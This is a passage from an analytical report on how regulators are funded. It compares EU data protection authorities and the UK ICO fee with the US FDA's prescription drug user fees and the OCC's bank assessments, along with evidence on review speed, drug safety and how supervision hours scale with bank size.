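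The commission had not always spent its existing budget, which weakened its case. It described the underspending as historic and said it could have hired more people in 2025 if the Department of Public Expenditure had not told it to pause recruitment for four to six weeks. Government control over hiring limited the commission's capacity separately from its budget.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has issued eight of the ten largest GDPR fines on record, according to DLA Piper. Its fines totalled about €4.5 billion by September 2026, but companies had paid barely €20 million (The Irish Times, *Why it may take years for Google to pay*, 2026). A court must confirm each fine before it becomes payable, and appeals can delay this for years. The money then goes to the treasury, so the commission gains no revenue by fining more. Even if it could keep the money, the total collected since 2018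 would not cover one year of its current budget.

### Austria

Austria's authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, is much smaller. In 2024 it had 53 employees and 19 administrative interns for a country of nine million people, and it received 3,813 complaints. It used interns because it had been unable to get enough permanent posts. Budget rules class interns as material expenses, and they have to leave after 12 months. In 2025 the authority announced that its budget for 2026 had fallen and that it would not replace most of the interns, who made up about a quarter of its workforce.

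noyb's *Budget cuts paralyse Austrian DPA* sets out what the authority then gave up. noyb is a Vienna-based privacy group, and the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works published a nearly identical account. The authority would now give opinions on draft laws only in exceptional cases. It would also open an investigation on its own initiative only if someone outside supplied concrete grounds to suspect a serious violation. It planned to concentrate on complaints, which it must handle, but expected longer delays there too. Most cases already took longer than the legal limit of six months.

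The two groups announced a complaint to the European Commission, alleging that Austria is breaking Article 52(4) by underfunding its authority. They cite the authority's growing list of duties and Germany's spending, which they say is about twice as much per head. ICCL's 2022 budget figures support the comparison, at roughly €1.25 a head in Germany and €0.50 in Austria. The Commission could open infringement proceedings in response. But spending less than Germany does not prove that Austria spends too little, and the GDPR sets no benchmark for adequate funding.

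Their other arguments are weaker. They contrast the 3,813 complaints with only 62 fines, but many complaints do not deserve a fine. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, said that proper fines would make the authority a "cash cow" and that one against Google could pay for Austria's share of a railway tunnel. Ireland is the lead authority for Google, so Austria could not normally impose that fine, and Ireland's experience suggests the money would take years to arrive.

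### The argument that money was not the main problem

ICCL looked at the same period and concluded that lack of funding did not appear to be the primary cause of weak enforcement against large technology companies. Budgets had doubled and Ireland's was among the five largest in the EU, yet decisions in major cases were still rare. ICCL mainly blamed Ireland's handling of cases and the European Commission for tolerating it.

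Under the lead-authority rule, when a company's use of data affects people in several countries, the authority where the company has its European headquarters leads the case. The others cannot comment until it issues a draft decision. If they disagree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) can settle the dispute by a binding vote. The rule spares companies from dealing with 27 investigations, but it also means that France or Germany cannot use its own larger staff to speed up an Irish case. Extra funding therefore does little for enforcement if it goes to an authority that is not leading the case.

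The Board had overruled Ireland in six of its eight decisions in EU-wide investigations. That is a small sample, but across the rest of Europe the Board had overruled a lead authority only once. Understaffing does not explain this well, because Ireland had already done those investigations and the dispute was about how severe the outcome should be. Ireland sued the Board over the limits of the Board's powers and lost in January 2025.

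ICCL also found that Ireland had closed 83% of its cross-border complaints by amicable resolution, a settlement between the person and the company. This finding is more ambiguous, because settling takes less work than investigating, so a short-staffed authority and a lenient one would both settle many complaints.

The length of cases is ambiguous evidence too. In September 2026 the Irish commission fined Google €403 million over its use of location data. The complaints dated from 2018 (The Irish Times, *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs*, 2026), and the inquiry began in 2020 (The Irish Times, *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches*, 2026). The inquiry took six years even though the commission's budget grew substantially during that time. But if a large case takes six years, the results of a 2020 budget increase would appear only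 around now. ICCL's count of decisions stopped in early 2023, so it probably reflects little of the effect of the money governments had just added.

Some of the delay comes from court proceedings, which would not go faster if regulators had more money or investigators. WhatsApp challenged a binding decision that the Board made against it in 2021. The EU's General Court declared the challenge inadmissible, and the Court of Justice did not rule on WhatsApp's appeal until February 2026.

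Cross-border enforcement has changed since ICCL wrote. The EDPB reports that cross-border procedures led to 572 final decisions in 2025 and that it issued no binding decisions, which it takes as a sign that authorities now agree more easily. Ireland concluded four large-scale inquiries that year and 208 cross-border complaints, 43% more complaints than in 2024. Its additional staff probably helped, though fewer disputes with other authorities would also speed up its work.

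The argument about money is hardest to settle for technical skill, because ICCL's report covers budgets and decisions but not specialists. In almost ten countries, FRA's interviewees said they had too few IT experts, and one authority had only two. Such an authority could double its legal staff and still be unable to check how an advertising system uses personal data. In 2025, seven years after the GDPR took effect, Ireland ran two recruitment competitions for technologists and started fitting out a technology lab.

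Authorities can share some of this expertise. The EDPB pays outside experts to produce tools and studies for all of them, including free software that checks whether websites comply with the law. In October 2025 it trained 50 people from 24 countries to audit AI systems. Sharing is a cheap way to help an authority that has two IT experts, but the authority still needs someone who can use the tools on a company that disputes the results.

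ICCL was therefore probably right about the largest cases in Ireland up to 2022, where the lead-authority rule and the commission's own choices mattered more than its budget. ICCL's conclusion does not apply to Austria, where an authority with 53 permanent staff stopped doing whole categories of work when its budget fell.

### The UK's fee on organisations that handle data

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, but it funds its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), differently. Most organisations that handle personal data must pay the ICO a yearly fee, which covers nearly all of its data protection work. Ministers set the fee's three tiers by regulations and raised all of them by 29.8% on 17 February 2025.

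| Tier | Organisations in it | Fee from 2018 | Fee since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turnover up to £632,000, or no more than 10 staff | £40 | £52 |
| 2 | Turnover up to £36 million, or no more than 250 staff | £60 | £78 |
| 3 | All others | £2,900 | £3,763 |

More than a million organisations pay, and they paid roughly £70 million a year in total before the increase. The higher rates should raise that to about £90 million if the number of payers holds steady. Even the lower figure is more than three times the €24.3 million that ICCL gives for the French authority in 2022, although the two countries have similar populations.

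The ICO's fee income closely follows the number of organisations that pay. If 100,000 new small businesses register, the ICO receives another £5.2 million a year without having to request it. An Irish or Austrian authority facing the same growth would have to persuade a ministry to increase its budget.

The ICO's fee does not keep pace with the growth of the companies that pay it. If a business grows from five employees to 300, and from £500,000 in turnover to £50 million, its fee rises from £52 to £3,763, but further growth does not raise it. A company can also stay in a low tier by meeting either the turnover limit or the staff limit, so one with nine employees and £500 million in turnover pays £52. In Ireland, ICCL found that eight technology companies accounted for 87% of cross-border complaints. If the ICO's hardest work is similarly concentrated, the companies responsible for it could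 grow tenfold without paying more.

An advantage of the flat top tier is that no organisation's fee is more than a tiny fraction of the ICO's income. A fee that rose with turnover would make the ICO depend more on the largest companies.

The ICO depends on ministers to set the fee that funds it, and they left that fee unchanged for almost seven years while consumer prices rose by nearly 30%. In 2024 the government proposed a 37.2% increase, then settled on 29.8%, which did little more than restore the fee's 2018 value in real terms. Growth in the number of payers had offset some of the ICO's loss in the meantime.

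Fines are a crude measure of enforcement, but the ICO has had a larger and steadier income than most European authorities without the UK becoming a leader in fines. Ireland, France and Luxembourg have the largest totals in DLA Piper's survey, and Ireland's total reflects which companies have their headquarters there.

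## The US Food and Drug Administration and industry user fees

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Like the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, it gets much of its money from the organisations it oversees. Every five years it negotiates with them over what the money will pay for, which the ICO does not do. The arrangement began with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), which Congress passed because the FDA was taking more than two years to review a typical new drug.

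### The backlog before 1992

A company that wants to sell a new drug sends FDA an application with its trial results, and FDA's reviewers judge whether the drug is safe and effective. In the late 1980s, reviews took 29 months on average, according to *FDA User Fees* (2023), a brief by ASPE, the policy research office of the US health department. ASPE mainly blames FDA's limited budget. Applications for antibiotics, heart-failure drugs and AIDS treatments piled up, and FDA lacked the staff to hold even the required meetings with companies.

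Review delays also made the applications worse. Woodcock and Junod recall in *PDUFA Lays the Foundation*, FDA's own history of the fees, that companies expected a long wait, so they submitted incomplete applications and finished them in the meantime.

FDA had resisted fees for more than thirty years. It argued that drug review protected the public, so taxpayers should pay for it, and that companies would pass the cost on to patients. It also had reason to fear that fees would replace its budget. In the 1960s the White House budget office considered cutting FDA's appropriation by the amount it thought the agency should collect in fees, roughly a third of the total. Federal policy also sent fee income to the Treasury, so agencies had little reason to collect it.

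Drug companies had opposed fees just as firmly, but by 1992 review delays were costing them sales. With the support of patient advocates, they agreed to pay if the money added to FDA's budget and the agency committed to faster reviews.

### How FDA sets the fees

Congress writes the revenue rules into law for five years at a time. Each year FDA starts from a base amount and adjusts it, mainly for inflation and for the review work it forecasts. The result is a revenue target, which was $1.479 billion for fiscal 2025. FDA then divides the target among the companies that have to pay, as FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2025) sets out:

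| Fee in fiscal 2025 | Share of the target | Amount of one fee | Expected number of fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application fee, paid once, when a company applies | 20%, or $296m | $4,310,002 | about 69 |
| Programme fee, paid every year for products already approved | 80%, or $1,183m | $403,889 | 2,929 |

An application without clinical data costs half as much. In 1993, the first year of the scheme, a full application cost $100,000.

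FDA sets these fees by dividing a revenue target among those who pay, so it does not earn more by attracting or approving more drugs. If the number of paying applications doubled and the target stayed the same, each fee would halve. A company also pays the application fee whether or not FDA approves its drug. Each exemption raises the fee for everyone else. FDA waives application fees for rare disease drugs and small companies' first applications, among others. In 2024 these exemptions covered 54% of applications, weighted by size, and added about $2.2 million to the fee for each remaining application.

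The forecast of review work matters because the number of applications is a poor measure of that work. FDA accepted 138 applications for review in fiscal 2013 and 128 in fiscal 2024. Over roughly the same period, the number of drugs that companies were testing in people under FDA's supervision rose 51%, to nearly 12,000, and requests for meetings rose 58%. A regulator funded only by a fixed fee per application would have lost income while its reviewers' workload grew.

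Drug companies can afford the fees. ASPE estimates that the fees made up 0.5% to 2% of the cost of developing a new drug, complex medical device or vaccine from 2000 to 2018.

### What FDA promises in return

Before each renewal, FDA and the industry's trade associations negotiate a "commitment letter", which lists what FDA will do over the next five years. The current letter, for 2023 to 2027, has 42 goals for timely review and more than 250 other commitments, such as pilot programmes, guidance documents and public reports.

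The FDA's main goal for drugs with a new active ingredient is to finish 90% of standard reviews within 12 months of submission and 90% of priority reviews within eight. Priority status is for drugs that could improve substantially on existing treatment. The FDA usually meets these goals. From 2018 to 2024, it finished 85% to 100% of standard reviews and 92% to 100% of priority reviews on time. It does worse at scheduling meetings with companies. In 2024, it scheduled 76% of the most urgent type on time, against a goal of 90%.

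PDUFA fees could originally pay only for work before a drug's approval. Congress later let FDA also spend them on some monitoring of drugs already on sale, on technology and on advice to companies early in development. FDA still cannot spend them on agency infrastructure or on work unrelated to prescription drugs.

Part of the reason is legal. In 1974 the US Supreme Court held that an agency can charge a fee for a special benefit to an identifiable recipient, but not for a benefit to the general public. Congress can avoid this limit by imposing a tax or a levy, but user fees still follow the same logic, and FDA presents PDUFA fees as payment for services that directly benefit the companies. A prompt decision benefits the company that asked for it, but a surprise inspection does not, or at least the company would not think so. Proposals for similar fees on AI developers face the same difficulty.

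### The trigger

Without a safeguard, Congress could use the fees to cut what taxpayers contribute, which is what FDA feared in the 1960s. PDUFA therefore lets FDA keep and use the fees only if two conditions hold, both of which take 1997 as their baseline:

1. Congress must give FDA as a whole at least as much in appropriations as it did in 1997, after adjusting for inflation.
2. FDA must spend at least as much appropriated money on drug review as it did in 1997, again adjusted for inflation.

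The law lets FDA miss the floor in the second condition by up to 3% without consequence. If FDA misses it by between 3% and 5%, it must reduce later fees by the part of the shortfall beyond 3%. If it misses by more than 5%, it loses the right to use the fees.

Suppose the floor for FDA's spending of taxpayers' money on drug review is $300 million. If FDA spends $291 million, it faces no penalty. If it spends $288 million, it has to reduce later fees by $3 million. If it spends $284 million, it loses access to all the fees, which now come to well over $1 billion a year.

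With a penalty this large, legislators who want to trim FDA's budget risk stopping the approval of new medicines, and the drug industry has reason to lobby for FDA's appropriation as well as its own fees. The second condition also protects spending on drug review in particular, so if Congress gives FDA a tight budget, the agency has to look for savings elsewhere. The floor's weakness is that it rises only with prices, not with the number or complexity of the drugs companies are developing, so fees have to cover nearly all of the growth in that work.

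### How much of FDA the fees pay for

The share from user fees depends on how much of FDA is counted. The PDUFA programme covers the review of new prescription drugs, while the human drugs programme also includes generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of existing medicines and have their own fees. The earliest and latest PDUFA figures below come from FDA's slides for its 2025 meeting, and most of the others come from ASPE.

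| Part of FDA | Fiscal year | Share paid by fees |
|---|---|---|
| PDUFA programme | 1993 | 7% |
| PDUFA programme | 2002 | 47% |
| PDUFA programme | 2024 | 78% |
| Human drugs programme | 2022 | 66% ($1.4 billion) |
| Human drugs programme | 2025 | over 70% |
| Biological products, such as vaccines | 2022 | 43% ($197 million) |
| Medical devices | 2022 | 35% ($228 million) |
| Tobacco products | 2022 | 100% |
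| All of FDA | 2022 | 46% ($2.9 billion) |

The human drugs figure for 2025 comes from *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* (Ziaks, Koda and colleagues, 2026). Taxpayers fund food safety almost entirely.

Spending on the PDUFA programme rose from $135 million in 1993 to $1.78 billion in 2024. Based on FDA's percentages, taxpayer funding grew from about $126 million to about $390 million, or roughly 40% after inflation, while fees grew from about $9 million to about $1.39 billion. As Congress intended, the trigger kept fees from replacing taxpayers' money, but companies paid for almost all the growth.

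### Faster approvals

The fees paid for more reviewers. *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*, an FDA white paper from the programme's second decade, reports the equivalent of 1,277 full-time staff working on new drug review in 1992 and 2,503 in 2004.

Approvals also became much faster, as Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, showed with data on 662 drugs:

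| Period | Mean months from application to approval | Median months |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–1986 | 33.6 | 27.1 |
| 1987–1992 | 28.2 | 23.8 |
| First PDUFA period, 1992–1997 | 18.6 | 15.2 |
| Second PDUFA period, 1997–2002 | 16.1 | 12.3 |

Approval times were already falling before 1992, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate PDUFA's effect. Berndt and colleagues used a regression to separate the earlier trend from any additional fall after the fees began, controlling for the type of disease, priority or rare-disease status, and whether the applicant was American. Approval times fell by about 1.7% a year before the fees, about 7.6% a year under the first PDUFA law, and about 3.6% a year under the second.

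The time to approval fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. If the old trend had continued, it would have fallen only to 20.4 months. PDUFA therefore accounts for about six of the ten months saved, which the paper rounds up to two-thirds.

The estimate depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The FDA also received the money and the deadlines at the same time, so the study cannot separate their effects on review speed. That matters to anyone who wants to copy the scheme, because a regulator can have either without the other. The slower gains after 1997 suggest that much of the early improvement came from clearing the queue, which a regulator can do only once.

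FDA can also meet its deadlines without approving anything, because a letter listing an application's problems counts as a completed review. Under the first PDUFA law, FDA met its goal of reviewing 90% of standard applications within 12 months, but only 14% of the standard drugs it eventually approved were approved in that time. The SEC's coverage figure has a similar flaw, since it counts every examination, however shallow.

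Approvals later became faster still. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) covers all 1,355 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1980 and 2022. The median approval time fell from 26.6 months before PDUFA to 9.9 months after 2012. Some of this speedup has little to do with fees, because the share of drugs that had at least one expedited route or special designation rose from 49% to 74%.

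### Deadlines and drug safety

Faster review could let more unsafe drugs onto the market. In 2002, GAO checked this by comparing safety withdrawals among drugs approved before and after the fees began. Companies had withdrawn six of the 193 drugs FDA approved in the eight years before (3.1%) and nine of the 259 it approved in the eight years after (3.5%). One fewer withdrawal in the later group would have reversed the comparison. Berndt's group also compared withdrawals in a 2005 follow-up paper and found no significant difference between the two periods.

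Those comparisons average over all approvals. In *Drug-review deadlines and safety problems* (2008), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the physicians Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn looked at when FDA made each decision. They found that approvals had bunched in the weeks before deadlines since PDUFA began. They also compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest. If deadlines only made reviewers more efficient, the drugs approved just before them should be no riskier than the others.

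The deadline drugs had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) and 4.4 times the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the most serious kind that FDA puts on a label. If 2% of other drugs were eventually withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of deadline drugs were. The withdrawal estimate is very imprecise because withdrawals are so rare.

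The trade publication Pink Sheet, in *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*, reported at the time that FDA was preparing a rebuttal to the finding, and FDA staff later disputed the data. In 2012, Carpenter and different co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline.

Better data would not fully answer another objection. A drug with a worrying side effect takes longer to review, so it is more likely to reach the deadline, and it is also more likely to cause safety problems later, however long the review lasts. Drugs approved at the deadline could therefore look dangerous even if deadlines did no harm. The bunching of approvals is harder to explain away, because drugs do not become ready for approval on a schedule agreed by Congress and industry. Deadlines probably changed some decisions, but the size of the effect on patients is uncertain.

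Carpenter and his co-authors recommended "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", according to Psychiatric Times, but did not conclude that FDA should give up user fees. They thought reviews would be just as quick under this approach. In 2008, FDA aimed to decide on most standard drugs within ten months of submission, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008). It now has 12 months for drugs with a new active ingredient.

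### What else travels with the renewal

A regulator that depends on fees might also go easy on the companies that pay them. Researchers have tested this more directly among bank supervisors, while much of the evidence for FDA concerns how the user-fee law has changed. For *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2022), Mitchell, Trivedi and Bach read the full text of every previous renewal, along with the public comments and meeting minutes for the one due in 2022. They concluded that provisions changing FDA's powers and procedures had tended to favour industry, by lowering evidence standards, shortening reviews and giving companies more of a role in FDA's decisions.

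They attribute this to bargaining power. FDA needs the programme to continue, Congress must renew it every five years, and the law requires FDA to negotiate with industry. Congress tends to add other provisions to a bill that has to pass, and industry is well placed to suggest them.

FDA describes the talks differently. It promises "No discussion of policy" in its slides, and BIO, the biotechnology trade association, told the agency's 2025 meeting that the programme cannot alter regulatory policy and that fees have no link to review outcomes. Both accounts can be right. The commitment letter deals with staff, timetables and meetings, but legislators can put anything they agree on in the accompanying bill. The 2012 renewal law, for example, created the "breakthrough therapy" designation and removed a requirement that drugs on one fast-approval route offer a benefit over existing treatments,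 according to Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues.

The legislation alone does not show what Congress would have done without user fees. Patient groups also wanted faster access to drugs, and some of these changes might have passed in a separate bill. A provision that industry likes does not necessarily harm patients.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, surveyed FDA medical officers in 1998, and 34 of them reported more pressure to approve new drugs than before 1995. The group was already a critic of the user-fee programme, and officers with complaints were probably the most likely to reply, so the survey is better evidence that some reviewers felt pressure than of how common it was.

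The public has a formal role in the negotiations, but FDA meets the industry behind closed doors and holds separate meetings with patients, consumers and others. Ziaks and colleagues studied the minutes of 22 of these meetings over three renewals. For the most recent renewal, they also found that 45 of 54 participants had ties to the pharmaceutical industry. Participants discussed regulatory flexibility at 18 of the 22 meetings, and staffing and resources at nine.

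The meetings are supposed to balance the industry talks, and they can hardly do so if most participants have ties to industry. Such ties do not make a patient group wrong, and many groups have few other sources of money. The Yale researchers want FDA to bring in more participants without industry ties and to make better use of what they contribute. They have called elsewhere for reform of the fee programme but do not propose to abolish it. Abolishing it would leave Congress to find more than $1 billion a year.

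### The work that fees did not build

Generic drugs are the best comparison with new ones, because FDA reviewed both but for twenty years collected fees only for new drugs. Applications for generics and the number of foreign factories making them grew faster than the agency's resources, and a backlog built up, much as it had for new drugs before 1992. In 2012 Congress created a separate fee for generics, which FDA and the manufacturers had negotiated. A regulator can have one well-funded review team and another that is badly overloaded, even when they do similar work, because a fee for one does little to help the other.

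Monitoring of drugs already on sale was also slow to benefit from the fees. The fees could not pay for it during the first ten years, even though faster approval meant that more drugs reached patients before their rarer side effects were known. The 2003–2007 agreement provided limited support, and the next one put more money into the safety system. *Resources for the Drug Safety System*, part of an influential National Academies review of drug safety, concluded that FDA lacked the resources for its mission and that appropriations for new drug review had stayed roughly flat in real terms since the fees began. PDUFA fees now help pay for Sentinel, the electronic system FDA uses to look for safety problems in health records.

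In 2023, FDA met nearly all its goals for reviewing new drugs, but it was further behind on factory inspections. GAO reported in 2024 that FDA had carried out 36% fewer inspections of drug factories in fiscal 2023 than in 2019. Pandemic travel restrictions caused the original drop, but inspections had not recovered, in large part because FDA was short of experienced investigators. About 16% of investigator posts were vacant in mid-2024, up from 9% in late 2021.

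FDA had foreseen some of this in 1983, when its analysts examined which of its activities could support a fee and judged inspections particularly unsuitable. FDA did not inspect factories on a regular schedule, so a company inspected more often than its competitors could see the fee as a penalty. The analysts instead picked out drug and device reviews and food additive petitions, because a company needs FDA's permission to sell those products.

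Fees can still fund inspections. PDUFA money covers inspections that FDA needs to decide on a particular application. The generics law goes further and charges each factory a yearly fee, which in 2023 was $37,544 for a domestic plant making active ingredients and $52,544 for a foreign one. A flat yearly fee avoids the problem that FDA's analysts identified, because a company pays the same however often inspectors visit. The law also aimed to have foreign factories inspected as often as domestic ones.

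Inspections fell after 2019 even though fees covered part of their cost. Investigators travel for much of the year, and drug companies can offer them better pay and a more settled life. Review jobs are also hard to fill, but reviewers do not have to spend weeks at a time at factories abroad. So the claim that fees build up the tasks they fund while other tasks lag holds well for new and generic drug reviews and for the early years of safety monitoring. It explains only part of the trouble with inspections, where FDA has struggled to keep staff as well as to pay them.

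Fees can also fail to keep up with demand for the work they fund. In the agreement that covered medical devices from 2018 to 2022, FDA and industry planned for about 2,350 requests a year for early advice. In some years, companies sent up to 1,000 more. A five-year agreement adjusts faster than a frozen appropriation, but it still depends on a forecast of demand.

### The staff cuts of 2025

In March 2025 the US health department announced that FDA would lose about 3,500 full-time employees. It said the cuts would fall mainly on administrative work and promised that they would not affect inspectors or the reviewers of drugs, devices and food, but FDA's review teams did shrink. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) refers to "significant workforce reductions" over the past year and supports dedicated funding to restore reviewer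 numbers. The Chamber represents business and generally favours smaller government, so its request for more regulators is some evidence that drug companies value them.

User fees did little to protect the FDA's staff from cuts. The industry was still paying and the agency still had goals to meet, but the executive branch decides how many people a federal agency employs. A regulator can therefore have funding that appropriations committees can't easily cut and still lose the staff it was meant to pay for. The same thing happened that year at the SEC, which had an ordinary appropriation.

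Cuts of this kind could also set off the trigger, because the second condition depends on what FDA spends on drug review, not just on what Congress grants. If an administration removes enough taxpayer-funded staff, FDA's spending could drop below the floor even with its appropriation intact, and it would lose the fees as well.

### The renewal due in 2027

FDA's authority to collect the fees expires on 30 September 2027. The agency began the renewal process with a public meeting in July 2025 and finished technical talks with industry in May 2026. It published the proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032 in August and took comments until 16 October. It must send its final recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027.

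Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, writes that the new user-fee agreement is, for the first time in thirty years, "shorter, cheaper, and lighter on hiring". The previous agreement planned for more than 200 new staff in FDA's review centres, according to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*. The new one puts its staffing money into replacing people who have left. American Action Forum's *PDUFA VIII* (2026) explains that FDA would publish hiring updates every quarter. The forum, a centre-right think tank, sees the loss of experienced staff as a central risk to the agreement, because FDA needs people to provide the promised better meetings and earlier advice.

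Several of the proposed changes deal with problems at factories, a leading reason FDA turns down applications. Companies could meet FDA about their factories before they apply and again after an inspection. FDA could then extend its deadline once, by three months, to give a company time to fix what the inspectors found, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). The extension would relax the deadline a little in the kind of case that worried Carpenter, though it is meant to get more drugs approved on the first attempt.

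The administration also wants to use the fees for industrial policy. A company would pay half the application fee if it had carried out at least one early-stage trial in the United States, and only American companies would qualify for the small-business waiver. FDA's revenue target would stay the same, so other applicants would make up the difference. If half of the 69 paying applications in 2025 had qualified for the discount, the full fee would have risen by a third, to about $5.7 million. A proposed new fee for companies seeking to sell some rare-disease drugs for more common conditions would offset part of the increase.

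Industry tried to tie the discount to quicker permission to start trials, but FDA refused to negotiate on that point. American Action Forum doubts that the discount will persuade many companies to move their trials, because companies run early trials abroad for reasons of time and cost. At a meeting in April 2026, patient and consumer groups asked for more openness about data and hiring, and questioned whether the drive for efficiency would compromise safety.

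Congress can change the proposal, but if it does not pass a renewal by the end of September 2027, FDA will lose the authority to collect the user fees that paid for 78% of its new-drug review programme in 2024.

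## Bank supervisors paid by the banks

Bank supervisors check whether banks are taking too much risk as well as whether they follow the law. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) does this for national banks and funds itself by charging them. Unlike the FDA's, its power to charge does not expire every five years, and it sets the rates without negotiating a package of commitments with the industry.

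Banking also has unusually good data on how much work supervision takes. The Federal Reserve, which supervises the companies that own banks, has recorded the hours its staff spend on each company, and economists have used those records to measure how supervision hours grow with company size.

### The OCC's fee schedule

The OCC bills each bank twice a year according to the total assets on its balance sheet. It charges in brackets, like income tax, but the rate falls as the bank grows. *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments* (2025) lists the charges for 2026. Every half-year, a bank pays $82.45 per million dollars on its assets between $2 million and $20 million. The rate drops in steps to $27.45 per million on assets above $250 billion.

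| | Bank with $1 billion | Bank with $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Charge on the lower brackets | $13,132 (first $200 million) | $7,031,393 (first $250 billion) |
| Charge on the remaining assets | 800 × $41.111 = $32,889 | 250,000 × $27.447 = $6,861,750 |
| Half-year bill | $46,021 | $13,893,143 |
| Full year, if assets stay the same | about $92,000 | about $27.8 million |
| Full year per million dollars of assets | $92 | $56 |

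The larger bank has 500 times the assets and pays about 300 times as much. Most of the discount comes at the lower end of the scale. A bank with $1 trillion would pay $55 per million dollars of assets, so among the largest banks the fee is close to proportional to size.

The OCC charges banks in poor condition more. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5, and the OCC adds 50% to the bill of a bank rated 3 and 100% for a rating of 4 or 5. The small bank in the table would pay about $184,000 if it were rated 4. The surcharge covers only the first $250 billion of assets, so the same rating would raise the large bank's bill by about half, to $41.8 million. The surcharge brings in more money when a bank needs more attention, but it also raises costs for banks already in trouble.

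The OCC also adjusts its fees for banks whose assets are a poor guide to the work of supervising them. Trust banks manage other people's money, which does not appear on their balance sheets, so the OCC adds a charge based on the assets they manage. From September 2027, the OCC will give a 35% discount on the assets that back stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, according to its *Calendar Year 2027 Fees and Assessments Structure*.

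Unlike the FDA, which fixes a total, the OCC fixes rates, so its income rises with bank assets without anyone approving an increase. Its income can also grow faster than its work. For 2025, the OCC raised its rates on assets above $40 billion by 16% and its other rates by 2.65% (OCC, 2024). In September 2025, the OCC's *Bulletin 2025-21* (2025) cut rates by 30% below $40 billion and by 22% above it. The OCC will cut all rates by another 25% on 1 January 2027, leaving them 41% to 48% lower than in early 2025.

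The OCC attributes the latest cut to operating efficiencies and a surplus that had been growing faster than its budget required. It also wants to attract new banks to the federal system. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Cuts Assessment Rates by 25 Percent for 2027* (2026), the OCC says the lower rates will leave it ample resources for training and technology. Evidently, the power to set its own fees lets an agency reduce its income as easily as raise it.

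How closely examiners inspect banks depends on policy as well as money. In August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and restricted reviews of past activity, known as "lookbacks", as Sanneh (2026) reports in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*.

### How many more hours a bigger bank needs

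*Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021; *Journal of Finance*, 2022) uses the hours that Federal Reserve staff recorded between 1998 and 2014 on about 770 companies that own banks, each with at least $1 billion in assets. The average company received about 1,500 hours a year, or roughly four-fifths of a full-time supervisor's time.

Hours rose almost in step with size. The elasticity, or the percentage rise in hours for a 1% rise in size, was slightly below 1 in the simplest comparison and about 0.8 after allowing for a jump in attention at $10 billion of assets. Riskier banks also received more hours, with a bank rated 3 receiving about 3.7 times as many as a bank of the same size rated 1.

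Those figures describe what supervisors did, which may differ from what the work requires. Supervisors might give a large bank extra time because its failure would hurt so many others. To separate the two, the study asked how many hours it takes to bring banks of different sizes, but equal riskiness, down to the same chance of getting into serious trouble. In its model, the hours needed grow with assets raised to a power:

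hours needed = a constant × assets^0.6

The power is the elasticity, so a bank 10% larger needs only about 6% more hours. Larger banks may need fewer hours per dollar partly because they are safer, and partly because some tasks, such as reading the rules on a type of loan or meeting the board, take about as long at a big bank as at a small one. The estimate was 0.52 when trouble was defined as a failure or a failing rating, 0.60 when it was defined as outright failure, and 0.76 when it was defined as very low profit. The table applies each estimate to a regulator whose companies all grow at the same rate while their number and riskiness stay the same.

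| Elasticity | Budget needed if every company doubles in size | Budget needed if every company grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 1.4 times | 3.3 times |
| 0.60 | 1.5 times | 4.0 times |
| 0.76 | 1.7 times | 5.8 times |
| 1.00 | 2.0 times | 10 times |

An elasticity below one means that a regulator's budget must grow as its companies do, but can grow more slowly than they do without making supervision less thorough. If every company grew 20% a year, an elasticity of 0.6 would require a budget increase of about 12% a year after inflation. The saving applies only when existing companies get bigger. Ten times as many banks of the same size would need ten times the budget.

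At an elasticity of 0.6, the $500 billion bank would take about 42 times as many hours as the $1 billion bank, yet the OCC charges it 300 times as much. Actual hours explain the difference, because supervisors give more weight to a large bank's troubles. Eisenbach and colleagues found that OCC fees and Federal Reserve hours respond to size and risk in similar ways. A fee nearly proportional to size pays for that extra caution about large banks.

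The study also measured the effect of supervisors' hours. Supervisors spend the most time on banks that are already in trouble, so a simple comparison would misleadingly link more hours with more failures. The study instead used differences in hours that had nothing to do with a bank's own risk. For example, the Federal Reserve examines many smaller, well-rated companies only every second year, and a bank gets fewer hours when others in the same district need more.

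On average, doubling supervisory hours cut the chance that a bank would fail or get a failing rating the next year by 2.3 percentage points, from a baseline of 5.3%. For banks already rated 3 or worse, it cut the chance by about eight points. More supervision also made banks more likely to have high operating costs, probably because compliance takes staff.

During the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve's workload grew faster than its staff. It began supervising companies such as Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and the ratings of many others worsened. The Fed increased its supervisory staff by about 50%, but only gradually. The study measures how scarce staff were by the value of one extra hour of supervision, which had risen by more than half by 2009 and did not return to its 2006 level until about 2014.

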